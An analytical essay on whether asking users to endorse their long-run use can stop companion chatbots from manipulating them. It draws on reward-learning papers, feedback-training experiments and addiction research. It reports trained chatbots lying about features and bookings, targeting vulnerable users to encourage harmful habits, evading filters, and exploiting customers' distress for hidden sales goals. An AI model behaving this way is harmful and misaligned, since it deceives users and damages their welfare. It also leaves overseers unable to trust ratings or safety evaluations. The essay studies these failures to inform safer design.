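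Carroll and colleagues explain how a chatbot trained to choose each reply separately could still carry out a campaign lasting weeks. Suppose a second model predicts, for each possible reply, how Ruth will score the whole month, and the chatbot picks the reply with the highest prediction. Its choices produce new months and new scores, on which the developer repeatedly retrains the predictor. Each round makes the chatbot better at earning a high score for the month, although it never plans beyond the next reply. If the predictions are accurate enough, the chatbot ends up behaving as it would with explicit long-term planning. They add that accurate predictions are hard to get and that real systems are messier. Still, a developer would need a trained predictor for endorsement checks, and this is the kind of component that makes such a campaign possible.

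Paying raters to judge Ruth's logs would not remove the incentive either. According to the paper, a system scored by an outside reader has a direct incentive to influence that reader. The chatbot would score well by writing conversations that look wholesome in a transcript, regardless of their effect on Ruth.

### Letting the user judge before she starts

The developer could instead ask for Ruth's standards before she first opens the app. It might describe several kinds of month to her, have her score each one, and use those scores throughout training. This is a form of initial reward. If Ruth would at that point give the persuaded month a 2, the same score as the merely cultivated one, persuasion earns 8 − 6w. It is then worse than cultivation at every weight below 1, because persuading her lowers engagement by one point without raising the score. Plain service again earns the most once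 w exceeds 5/9.

Scoring by Ruth's earlier standards also gives the chatbot no incentive to change her mind for the better. Suppose it could encourage her to join a choir, which she expects to hate. She would talk to it less, so E is 3. She would come to love the choir and score the month 9 afterward, though she would have scored it 3 before starting. Under her later standards, the chatbot's reward for encouraging her is 3 + 6w, which is higher than even the reward for persuasion when w exceeds 5/7. The reward under her earlier standards is 3 whatever the value of w, and never exceeds the reward for plain service.

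Carroll and colleagues call the broader problem reward lock-in. They imagine Charlie, who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot first learns his preferences. A chatbot trained on those preferences may keep encouraging the patterns, even if he would otherwise have questioned them. Bob's case is worse. If he is already a believer when the system learns his standards, it will keep him one and win him back if he loses his faith. Asking him again every month doesn't necessarily solve this, because he will repeat the beliefs the system has preserved. For the same reason, a developer can't assume that Ruth's answers at sign-up are free of AI influence, since she may have spent the previous year with another companion app.

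Maximising initial reward can also change the person. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. A system that maximises reward by his initial standards pushes him into poetry, and he comes to dislike the life, valuing each further step at −10. The system keeps encouraging him because his initial standards still determine its reward. Similarly, a tutor could ignore a student who signs up for a strict evening study programme and then discovers that she hates it.

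### Restricting influence directly

Other proposals limit how a system changes the person, instead of choosing one moment and judging the system by the standards she holds then. These proposals need a definition of influence. A person's standards would change over time even without the system, and Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences her if it makes those changes, or their probabilities, different from what they would have been if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person. The definition deliberately includes influence that is only a side effect of maximising the objective.

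A natural step is to subtract from the system's reward a penalty for changing users' preferences. Carroll and other colleagues proposed this for recommenders in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Carroll and colleagues later described the method as inferring simulated users' preferences from their histories, learning how those preferences changed, and evaluating recommendations by the preferences users would have had without the system. This required assuming a known relation between what people prefer and what they choose.

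A penalty would subtract λD from the reward, where D is the size of the change in Ruth and λ sets how much it counts. With w at 0.6, the reward before the penalty is 7.4 for persuasion, 6.6 for the choir, 5.2 for plain service and 4.8 for cultivation. Suppose persuasion and the choir each shift her by 3 points from where she would have been, cultivation shifts her by 2, and plain service doesn't shift her. Persuasion then falls below plain service once λ exceeds about 0.73, but the choir does so at about 0.47, and no value of λ makes the choir the best option. If joining the choir shifted her by only 1 point, it would be the best option for any λ between 0.4 and 1.4. A penalty on the size of a change is therefore useful where harmful changes tend to be larger than welcome ones, but Ruth's change of heart about singing could easily be larger than the change persuasion makes in her.

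*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) leaves a system free to affect a person but tries to remove the benefit of doing so. The designer first marks part of the world as delicate, meaning the system should not use it as a means to an end. In a small demonstration, an agent can take a long path for a small reward, or a short path on which a person is standing. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The modified objective calculates the reward as if the person stayed on the path whatever the agent did, so pushing her gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. The agent still responds to where the person actually is, so it can use the short path if she is off it for some other reason.

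If the developer marked Ruth's standards as delicate, it would score a persuaded month at 2, the score she would have given it unpersuaded. Persuasion would then earn 8 − 6w, as it does when the pre-use self is the judge. The developer could also mark her want as delicate. If leaving out the strengthened want reduces cultivation's engagement score from 9 to 5, cultivation earns 5 − 3w, and plain service beats it at any weight above 1/5. This approach improves on reweighting the original scores because it deals with the want as well as the approval.

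The calculation depends on what a persuaded user would have said if the chatbot had not persuaded her, which nobody can observe. Side effects are another difficulty. A flattering chatbot may hold Ruth's attention for reasons unrelated to her standards, so that the engagement counts as legitimate under the modified objective, and still leave her convinced that the evenings are good for her. Carroll and colleagues point out that the approach relies on such accidental effects being fairly harmless, a condition called stability, and that results from the simulated recommender in the 2022 paper suggest many real settings do not meet it.

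Carroll and colleagues offer a remedy of their own, which they call unambiguous desirability. A policy has this property if every cognitive state the person could reach values it at least as highly as having no system at all:

EUθ(policy) ≥ EUθ(inaction), for every θ in Θ

Here EUθ is the expected total reward by the standards of θ. From the policies that pass, the designer picks one such that no other is better for some versions of the person without being worse for others. The idea has a precedent in the debate about nudges, which are small changes to how choices are presented. According to the paper, Paul and Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if people are better off by their own judgment afterwards. This is close to the reasoning behind an endorsement check. Pettigrew replies that a manipulative nudge could pass that test by changing people's judgment, and asks that they agree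 both before and after the nudge.

This criterion does allow some influence. The paper describes Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher each prefer their own career, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst, so a system may help Taylor into either. Suppose Ruth's earlier and later selves would both score evenings without any chatbot at 5. Persuasion and the choir both fail because her earlier self scores them at 2 and 3. Plain service would pass if both selves gave it a 6, but the rule counts every version of her that any policy could produce, so it fails if one of those versions would be ashamed of talking to machines at all. For Bob, inaction is the only policy that passes, and Carroll and colleagues accept that this will be true in many settings.

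Their examples prove that each objective can go wrong, but don't show how often this happens. They chose numbers that people might plausibly report, and assumed full knowledge of how users' standards change. They argue that this assumption strengthens their case, because a designer who knew everything about people's stated preferences would still have to decide which influence to allow.

### Whether a limit on influence can be measured

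Kanwal and Tran make that decision openly and spread it over several constraints. Their endorsement constraint has the weakness of final reward, because a chatbot that has persuaded Ruth leaves her with no revision of events that she would prefer. The protection has to come from their limit on influence, which compares her expected preferences under the chatbot's policy, π, with those under a baseline policy, π₀:

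Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀])

The function d is some measure of distance. The sum of Δ(t) over the whole period must stay within a budget B, and Δ(t) must stay below a maximum δ at every step.

Kanwal and Tran intend the maximum at each step to limit how fast preferences change, but as written it limits how far they are from the baseline at any moment. A chatbot that moved Ruth by almost the full δ overnight would satisfy it, while one that took a year to move her slightly more than δ would not. To limit speed, the constraint would have to compare preferences at each step with those at the step before. It also uses expected preferences, so if θ is a set of numbers and the policy is as likely to push a user one way as the other, the averages can match the baseline exactly while every individual ends up far from it.

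Both problems are straightforward to fix mathematically. Measuring θ is harder, because a person's preferences are not directly observable and Kanwal and Tran expect a system to infer them from behaviour, feedback and language. A chatbot might influence all of these, including Ruth's Sunday answers.

They suggest a partial way round this: comparing how people act in one fixed decision. A developer could describe a month in the life of a fictional user who talks to a chatbot until eleven most nights, and ask real users to score it. Everyone scores the same month, so a difference in scores reflects a difference in the people scoring it. To measure the chatbot's effect on the scores, the developer would randomly give some users a baseline version and compare the groups. With 1,000 people in each group and a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of 2.5 on a 10-point scale), the 95 per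 cent margin of error on the difference would be about 0.22 points, so a shift of half a point would be clear.

That measures influence on the average user, but it gives almost no information about Ruth, who can't be in both groups. A chatbot that moved her by 0.02 points a day would stay within the margin for about the first ten days, but would have moved her by 1.8 points after ninety. She might also judge the fictional user harshly but make an exception for herself, because the chatbot has told her that their talks are different.

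The baseline is also a choice. Kanwal and Tran say it could be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor's influence in education. They concede that no intervention is the wrong baseline when a person is already on a harmful course, such as addiction. If Ruth was already dependent on another app when she started using this one, a strict limit would count her recovery as influence.

False beliefs, such as Ruth's about her sleep, are easier to check. Another of their constraints is that a system should not, on average, increase the error in factual beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This covers persuasion through false claims, but not a chatbot that tells Ruth only true things and chooses which ones to mention at bedtime.

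## Training experiments with delayed feedback and user feedback

A month of bad nights can show Ruth if the chatbot has misled her about her sleep, but if it has changed her idea of a good evening, no such evidence can prove the new idea wrong. Two kinds of experiment on trained language models bear on this difference. In one, raters see the consequences of a chatbot's advice before they judge it. In the other, training rewards a chatbot for the approval of users it can influence.

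### Rating advice after its consequences

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that people who rate advice immediately have to guess how it will turn out, and that the advice itself can distort their guess. The paper instead proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which raters see a simulated outcome before they rate the advice.

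The experiments use three tasks, in which a chatbot helps a customer choose a restaurant, an online course or a product from an online shop. The customer has three options, each with a price and eight features that only the chatbot can see. She has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Her true utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if her choice lacks the required feature. Otherwise, it is the lowest price among the options with that feature, divided by the price she paid. For example, if she pays $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest one costs $1,438, her utility is about 0.77.

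The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customers. It talked to two competing chatbots, made its choices and picked the service it preferred. It gave this preference right after the conversations under immediate feedback, and after learning whether its purchase met the requirement under partial hindsight. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons for each task and used them to train two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used both PPO, which trains the chatbot against a separate model of the rater's preferences, and DPO, which trains it on the comparisons directly.

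They then recruited 200 people to test two versions of the shopping assistant. Each participant received a requirement, asked the chatbot questions from a short menu, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and regret was measured by whether buyers chose to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
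|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers: satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated customers: true utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| Real participants: rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Real participants: rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real participants: true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Real participants: regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The simulated results are for Llama-2-7B trained with PPO, and the human results are for Llama-3-8B trained with DPO. Training on immediate feedback taught the chatbot to claim features the products lacked. Human participants rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. A developer who collected only the first rating would therefore have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

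Hindsight helps because the chatbot's claims about a product don't change what the customer receives. If it convinces her that a 4K television is an 8K one, she will still receive a 4K television. In the training method, a model of the world simulates the outcome without seeing what the chatbot said about the products, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the customer's expectations. The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. When Liang and colleagues used the small Llama-2-7B to simulate outcomes, true utility after PPO training was still 0.12.

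The human study is not evidence for a washout, because half the participants finished the whole task in less than five minutes. They changed their ratings because of the information they received. This gives Ruth's developer a reason to show her a record of her sleep before asking about her evenings, whether it asks on the same night or a month later.

Feedback given in hindsight also can't correct mistakes that the user never discovers. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight recommended one for $950 as the only suitable option, although another suitable one cost $770. The customer would later find that her dishwasher had adjustable racks and have no reason to complain. Similarly, Ruth's log covers the evenings she spent with the chatbot but not the ones she might have spent with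 friends.

The consequences must also have had time to appear. Liang and colleagues prove a bound on how far a comparison between two chatbots can be off when the rater sees only N steps of consequences:

error ≤ γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight given to each step relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible values of a step. Suppose each step is a week, γ is 0.9 and every week is worth between 0 and 1. A rater who has seen the starting week and the next four could be off by up to 5.9, out of a largest possible difference of 10. After a year, the maximum error is below 0.04. A monthly check could therefore miss most of a harm that builds up slowly.

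### Training on the approval of users who are easily influenced

A few months before RLHS, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a chatbot's reward comes from the user it is talking to. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers retrained the model to imitate the top sixteenth of conversations and avoid the bottom sixteenth.

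The conversations covered personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics. In the booking task, the booking tool always failed, and users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot admitted this. After a few rounds, the chatbot was telling them that the booking had succeeded. In conversations about personal problems, some simulated users wanted permission to continue a harmful habit and rewarded the chatbot for giving it, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.

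Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users in the personal-problems task easy to influence. Even when these were 2 per cent of the total, the trained model encouraged their harmful habits and behaved appropriately with everyone else. In the first version, it could recognise them from background notes that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In another, the notes mentioned no weakness, but the easily influenced users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to tell them apart by this preference. In a third, the opening messages were identical and the model had to work out the difference during the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75 per cent of conversations with easily influenced users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

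An average endorsement score could easily hide this. Suppose 98 users in 100 give their month a 6, and the other two would give it a 3, but the chatbot persuades them to give it a 9. The average rises from 5.94 to 6.06, and the developer sees a slight improvement. To find the problem, the developer would have to look at the users whose scores changed most and at what the chatbot said to them.

The mitigations worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75 per cent of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It improved the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, which made the model look safer than it was. They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about successful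 bookings and began to discourage users from booking at all. The filter often missed this, although its instructions included a warning about concealed errors.

### Later work with real users and newer models

The experiments of 2024 used small models and invented users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained a chatbot on the reactions of real users. Users of Meta AI can attach a heart emoji to a reply, though only about 0.1 per cent of replies received one. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, and added this prediction to rewards for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test, giving the prediction a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28 per cent.

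The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly. It scored lower on helpfulness and safety in offline tests, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the chatbot began ending its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often left hearts at the end of a conversation, which may explain why farewells increased the reward.

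Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week. That makes hearts a doubtful substitute for endorsement, since people return to an app out of wanting as well as liking. The researchers warn that very long-term signals, such as whether a user stays, can be much harder to model than reactions to single replies. A score for a whole month would probably be hard to model too.

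More recent models can also exploit what users disclose about themselves. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden sales goal that contradicted the advice each model would otherwise give. Fourteen pushed the goal, while the exception, GPT-6.1-sol, did so in at most 2.1 per cent of replies. Twelve used a customer's distress or lack of money as an argument for the goal. Among the nine open-source models, this kind of pressure was 10.4 percentage points more common when a customer said that money was extremely tight than when they said it wasn't an issue, after adjusting for how the models behaved without a goal. The experiment tested how models follow instructions, so it shows that most of these models can already use the technique, but not that a reward for endorsement would teach them to use it.

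Jiang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which people took advice from GPT-4o while it pursued a hidden objective. Their odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they rated GPT-4o as helpful. As in the shopping study, people who didn't know how they had been steered could not report it in a rating.

### Corrected facts and altered standards

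In the booking task, hindsight would probably solve the problem that Williams and colleagues found, because a user who arrives at the airport without a ticket will not approve of the chatbot that claimed to have booked it. But another of their tasks shows that feedback after the event can also reward bad advice. A simulated user was unsure whether to try something risky, such as online gambling, and decided after hearing the chatbot's advice. Simulated users who went ahead had a good first experience and could rate the rest of the conversation more highly as a result. Training led the chatbot to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues concede that the setup is unrealistic, because the harmful choice always went well at first. Still, a user could plausibly enjoy evenings with a companion chatbot long before they do any harm.

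Waiting longer would correct that mistake but would not by itself correct a change in the user's standards. In the shopping experiments, the researchers set the requirement and never changed it, and the proofs in *RLHS* also hold the customer's preferences fixed. Suppose that a chatbot instead convinces a customer that she would never notice the difference between 4K and 8K. She buys a cheap 4K television, learns that it is 4K and gives the service 5 out of 5. By the researchers' measure her utility is −1, but she is delighted. Since she already knows the facts about the television, giving her more time to learn them would not settle whether the chatbot misled her or saved her money.

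The two kinds of influence can be separated in a score. Let S(b, θ) be the score Ruth gives when she believes b about her month and judges it by standards θ. Without persuasion, she would have had true beliefs b₀ and standards θ₀. Persuasion leaves her with b₁ and θ₁. The resulting rise in her score is

S(b₁, θ₁) − S(b₀, θ₀) = [S(b₁, θ₁) − S(b₀, θ₁)] + [S(b₀, θ₁) − S(b₀, θ₀)]

The first bracket is the part due to false belief, which full hindsight reduces to zero, and the second is the part due to altered standards, which hindsight does not change. In the earlier example, persuasion raised Ruth's score from 2 to 7. If 3 of those 5 points came from believing that the talks improved her sleep, a sleep record would lower her score to 4, and plain service would earn the most reward at any weight above 2/3. If only 1 point came from that belief, her score would fall to 6, and plain service would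 not earn the most reward at any weight.

A developer could estimate the first bracket by asking Ruth for a score before and after showing her the sleep record. The second is harder to estimate because it depends on the standards she would have had without the chatbot. Even with perfect information, an endorsement check would have the same weakness as the final-reward objective, because it would judge the whole month by the standards she holds at the end.

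Williams and colleagues call what they found "feedback gaming", in which a system exploits weaknesses in how people already give feedback. They reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes to a person's values, which they do not claim to have shown. Their results are strong evidence that a system can learn through training to identify users who will approve of bad treatment, but much weaker evidence that it can learn to turn people like Ruth into such users. An endorsement check is vulnerable to a system that targets these users even if the system never changes anyone's values.

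### What simulated users cannot show

*RLHS* used Llama-3.1-70B to simulate customers. In ten shopping scenarios, the model always preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 human participants, and its purchases matched theirs 95 per cent of the time. These were judgments about whether a product met a stated requirement, so the agreement is little evidence that a model can predict how someone will feel about the way they spent their evenings over three months.

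A simulated user's reflection is text that another model produces from the experimenter's instructions. If the instructions describe a gullible patient, the feedback reflects the model's idea of a gullible patient. The simulated user has no habitual urge to use the AI, and a washout period without the AI changes nothing unless the instructions specify a change. An experimenter could instruct it to adopt new standards after enough persuasion, but the result would depend on how quickly the experimenter chose to have those standards change. Such experiments can show that training finds a form of influence that increases reward if one exists, but not how often real people are susceptible to it or whether they are less susceptible in their considered judgments than in their immediate ones.

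Studies with real participants can measure some of this. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports tests of how AI systems change people's beliefs and behaviour in public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, Britain and India.

None of these experiments rewarded a model based on whether people endorsed their long-run usage. Liang and colleagues trained on single choices, Williams and colleagues on conversations of one or two turns, and Han and colleagues on reactions to single replies. Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and did not significantly increase harmful behaviour compared with training on the short conversations. Their results don't show what a model trained with a better method would learn from a month of usage.

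Testing the proposal itself would require real users, randomly assigned to at least two chatbots. The developer would ask both groups the same endorsement questions but train only one chatbot on the answers. Suppose that chatbot's users came to approve more of how they spent their evenings. If they also slept better and ended conversations when they meant to, the training would have improved the service. If their evenings were no different from the other group's, and they had also become more lenient towards a fictional user who talks to a chatbot until eleven most nights, the training would more likely have changed their standards.

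## Studies of addiction and habit on whether distance from use changes the answer

Simulated users cannot show whether the pull Ruth feels at nine affects what she says about her evenings. People addicted to drugs often feel such a pull very strongly, and researchers have studied when it comes, how long it lasts and how it affects their judgment. Ruth may not be addicted to anything, but the drug studies suggest what a strong want could do to her Sunday answers. Experiments with Facebook and smartphone users give some idea of what ordinary wants do.

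### When a sensitized want is active

Incentive sensitization produces intermittent craving. According to Robinson and Berridge, an addicted person's dopamine system overreacts mostly when she encounters something she associates with the drug, though vividly imagining the drug can have the same effect.

*Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (Holton and Berridge, 2014) draws on experiments by Cindy Wyvell that show how closely wanting can follow a cue. Wyvell trained rats to press a lever for sugar and, on other days, to associate a sound with free sugar. She then gave some of them amphetamine, which releases dopamine, directly into the brain. Without the sound, these rats pressed no more than the others. When they heard it, they pressed more than four times as often as before, and over 50 per cent more than untreated rats that heard it. The increase ended when the sound stopped. Wyvell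 gave another group amphetamine and tested them after ten days without it. The sound still made them press twice as often as rats that had never had the drug.

A person's state can strengthen their response to a cue. Robinson and Berridge list stress, appetite, emotional excitement and withdrawal as states that do this, and they note that even happy events such as a promotion reportedly lead some people to relapse. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* illustrates the same interaction with an everyday example, that it is unwise to shop while hungry.

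Settings can also suppress a craving. Robinson and Berridge cite research showing that flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette during a long flight until it nears its end. The time since their last cigarette can't explain this alone, because it increases steadily throughout the flight. The prospect of being able to smoke changes as the flight nears its end. If Ruth never opens the app at her sister's house, she may feel no pull there even a few hours after her last conversation.

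Withdrawal fades within days or weeks, while sensitization can last for months or years after a person stops the drug. Holton and Berridge distinguish a dispositional desire, the lasting readiness to want something, from an occurrent desire, the craving that a cue sets off. When the developer asks Ruth on a quiet Sunday, the craving is absent, but she still has the readiness to want.

The proposal's central prediction is that the want will influence Ruth's answer less on Sunday, when she doesn't feel it, than at nine in the evening. This assumes that a want affects her judgment while she feels it, and philosophers of addiction disagree about whether it does.

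### Whether a craving changes what a person thinks

Holton and Berridge think addictive desires are distinctive because a person's beliefs don't weaken them. In *The Addict in Us All* (2014), Dill and Holton contrast this with wanting a new gadget, a desire that fades without any need to resist it when the reviews turn out to be terrible. Addicts can regard a drug as worthless and harmful, expect no pleasure from it, and still want it intensely. Holton and Berridge think such a craving works more like an intention, which leads to action unless the person stops it, than like a consideration to weigh.

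If Ruth's want is like this, she could open the app at nine even though she thinks it is a poor way to spend the evening, much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes a drug he would rather refuse. She would then give the same answer at nine as on Sunday. The developer would have good reason to ask her, but wouldn't particularly need to wait until Sunday.

Levy (2018), in *Addiction*, disagrees about what happens when people lapse. He points out that a lapse often takes hours or days of preparation. An abstinent addict may have to raise money, find a dealer and invent a story for his family. Levy thinks the best explanation of such organised behaviour is that the addict has come to judge that, on this occasion, he ought to take the drug. Levy borrows the term "judgment-shift" from Holton's earlier work, where it means revising a resolution too hastily because of the circumstances it was supposed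 to withstand.

On Levy's account, a cue causes a surge of dopamine, which signals that the world is better than expected, and the brain revises its picture of the world to match. The person may notice only a thought that it would be fun to see an old friend. The friend suggests a bar where they used to take drugs together, and that cue leads to another revision. At each step she acts on what she then thinks best. Like all resolutions, hers also had unstated exceptions, so she can tell herself that today counts as one because it has been unusually stressful. Levy calls this the belief oscillation hypothesis. If it describes Ruth, her "no" on Sunday and her "yes" at nine are both sincere, and a Sunday check records only one of the two judgments she alternates between.

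Part of this disagreement is about dopamine. Holton and Berridge deny that its main function is to change beliefs. They point out that rats with almost none of the relevant dopamine can still learn to dislike a food that made them sick. This shows that some learning doesn't depend on dopamine, but not that a surge of dopamine never alters a belief. Levy's argument from planning isn't conclusive either, because a person can plan carefully to do something she thinks is a mistake. Robinson and Berridge also stress how ingenious addicts are in obtaining drugs, but they attribute this to intense wanting. Levy claims only that judgment-shift explains many lapses, so the two accounts may fit different lapses.

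The two accounts predict different results from an endorsement check. Suppose Ruth would score her use of the app at 3 on Sunday. If her judgment is insulated from the want, she should also give it about 3 at nine in the evening, when she feels the pull. If her judgment oscillates, she might give it 8. In that case, if she feels the pull for a tenth of her waking hours, a developer who always asked on Sunday would record 3, and one who asked at random moments would record an average of 3.5. Neither score would show the 5-point gap, which is the best sign that the want is affecting her judgment. To detect it, the developer would have to ask at both times and compare the scores.

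A gap between Ruth's two answers would not prove that the Sunday one is right. Levy gives a reason to trust the resolution to abstain from drugs: the mechanism that overturns it responds poorly to reasons. Addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, whatever the person gets out of them. Dill and Holton see no sign that web-surfing or gambling does this, although they think people's desires for these activities can still become insulated from their judgment. Holton and Berridge infer that behavioural addictions must have started with something pleasant or otherwise beneficial. Ruth's answer at nine might therefore reflect a real comfort that she gets from the chatbot and forgets on Sunday, when she isn't lonely.

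### Answers from people who are deprived, satisfied or regretful

In 2007, Badger and colleagues tested whether craving changes how people value a drug, even a dose they will take on another day. They asked thirteen heroin addicts being treated with buprenorphine, a heroin substitute, to choose between money and an extra dose five days later. The patients made some choices just before a scheduled dose, when they were craving it, and others just after. They valued the extra dose at a median of $60 before and $35 after. When the extra dose was available immediately, patients who were craving valued it at $75, according to the British Psychological Society's summary of the study.

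A patient's craving on the day of the question did not predict how much he would need a dose five days later, yet it raised the price he put on that dose by about 70 per cent. This supports asking Ruth when she doesn't feel an urge to use the app. But Badger and colleagues concluded that patients whose craving was satisfied also erred, by underestimating how deprivation would affect them. When Ruth says on Sunday that she would like to use the app for four hours a week, she may be underestimating how empty Tuesday evening will feel. She could be right about her goal and still be wrong about what she will do.

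The price of a dose is also a doubtful measure of endorsement. A patient might pay $60 for a dose he thinks he shouldn't take, because craving has changed his offer but not his judgment. In *Behavioral Economic Analysis of Cue-elicited Craving for Alcohol*, MacKillop, O'Hagen and colleagues (2010) used a similar measure with 92 heavy drinkers and found that alcohol cues increased both their craving and how much they would spend on drink. To decide between Levy and Holton, researchers would need to ask people who are craving what they think of their use as well as what they would pay.

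Surveys of smokers do ask for a judgment. For *The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries*, Fong, Hammond and colleagues (2004) interviewed over 8,000 adult smokers by telephone in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia. About 90 per cent agreed that if they had to do it over again, they would not have started smoking. They were not required to abstain beforehand, and many had presumably smoked that day. Evidently a strong and recently satisfied want doesn't prevent most people from regretting the habit. This favours Holton and Berridge, at least when people are asked in a calm telephone conversation.

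Later surveys found lower figures. Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues (2017), in *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke*, analysed answers from 1,331 American smokers in 2014. When asked if they would start smoking again, 71.5 per cent said no, about 21 per cent said they didn't know and about 8 per cent said yes. Nayak and colleagues suggest that the answer options and the use of a web panel instead of the telephone may explain some of the difference from earlier results. Among smokers who gave a definite answer, about 90 per cent expressed regret, almost the same as the earlier figure. A developer who offered no "don't know" option might therefore count many unsure users as endorsing a want or regretting it.

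Regretting having started is also somewhat different from disapproving of present use. A smoker might wish she had never begun and still think that, given how things are, the evening cigarette is worth having. In the 2014 survey, about 62 per cent had not tried to quit in the past year, although only 13 per cent had no desire to. Ruth could similarly be asked whether she wishes she had never installed the app, and her answer might differ from her answer to a question about last month.

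Smokers also have decades of public information about what smoking does. In the 2014 survey, people who thought a lot about its effects on their health had about eight times the odds of regretting it, after adjustment for demographic differences. The survey can't show whether the thinking or the regret came first. Still, it would be unwise to expect 90 per cent of chatbot users to recognise a harmful habit when nobody has yet told them what the harm is. Nayak and colleagues also review evidence that smokers justify their habit by telling themselves that it reduces stress or that non-smokers get lung cancer too. A companion chatbot could supply such justifications itself and tailor them to the user.

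### Weeks without use

Some wants can grow stronger during a longer break. In what researchers call incubation of craving, a person's or animal's craving for a drug is stronger after a month of abstinence than in the first few days. Robinson and Berridge suggest this is partly because very heavy use produces tolerance, which can hide sensitization for days or weeks after the drug is stopped. As the tolerance fades, the sensitized response to cues becomes visible again. After a month, a recovering user may therefore feel well and judge clearly, yet be more vulnerable to old cues than before.

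If apps had the same effect, an endorsement check after a 30-day washout could wrongly suggest that the want had gone. Ruth might report on day 30 that she had lost interest in the app, then see its icon on day 31 and talk to it until midnight. She would have been wrong about the want, though her judgment of the past month could still be sound.

Four weeks without Facebook had no such effect on average. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 American users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median answer was $100. The researchers randomly chose some of the 61 per cent who asked for less than $102 and paid them to deactivate. The rest were the control group.

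Deactivating Facebook freed about an hour a day and slightly increased people's reported well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations. Several weeks after the break ended, people who had taken it were using the Facebook mobile app about 22 per cent less than the control group. If craving had commonly grown during the break, they should have been using it more. A minority may still have returned to heavier use, which an average can't rule out. Facebook use is also a much weaker habit than cocaine use.

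The experiment also comes close to testing how a long break from use affects endorsement. About 80 per cent of those who deactivated Facebook for four weeks agreed that the break had been good for them. They were also more likely than the control group to think that people would miss Facebook if they used it less. These effects roughly cancelled out, so the two groups gave similar answers when asked whether Facebook was good or bad overall. The break did, however, change how much people later used Facebook.

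The result has two plausible explanations. The control group may already have been judging Facebook fairly freely, since they were answering a survey and not a question in the middle of scrolling. Alternatively, four weeks away may have removed one bias but made people more aware of the benefits they were missing, as Watson's remarks about hunger and dining would suggest. Either way, a developer shouldn't expect a month without use to reveal widespread disapproval that a question on an ordinary day would miss. The result applies only to people who would give up Facebook for about $100, and those who asked for more probably included many of the users with the strongest wants.

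### Separating habit from poor self-control

A person may use an app heavily because past use has made her want it more, because she gives in to temptation against her own plans, or both. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song separated these causes in *Digital Addiction* (2022), the experiment in which most users who could set limits on their phones did so. It followed about 2,000 Americans with Android phones for several months and focused on social media, web browsers and YouTube.

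To measure habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen quarter of participants to use these apps less for about three weeks, at $50 for each hour by which they cut their average daily use. The payment reduced use by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after it ended, these participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the next three weeks 12 minutes less. The economists treat this remaining difference as evidence of habit because, without the payment, it must have come from having used the apps less before.

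The limits measured self-control, because a person who uses an app a great deal, but exactly as much as she plans to, has no reason to restrict herself. Many participants kept their limits, which suggests that they expected to exceed their own plans without them. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song put the results into a model of consumer behaviour and estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31 per cent of the use of these apps. In the model, people would choose the other 69 per cent even with perfect self-control, though some of that use might still reflect a cultivated want that they have come to accept.

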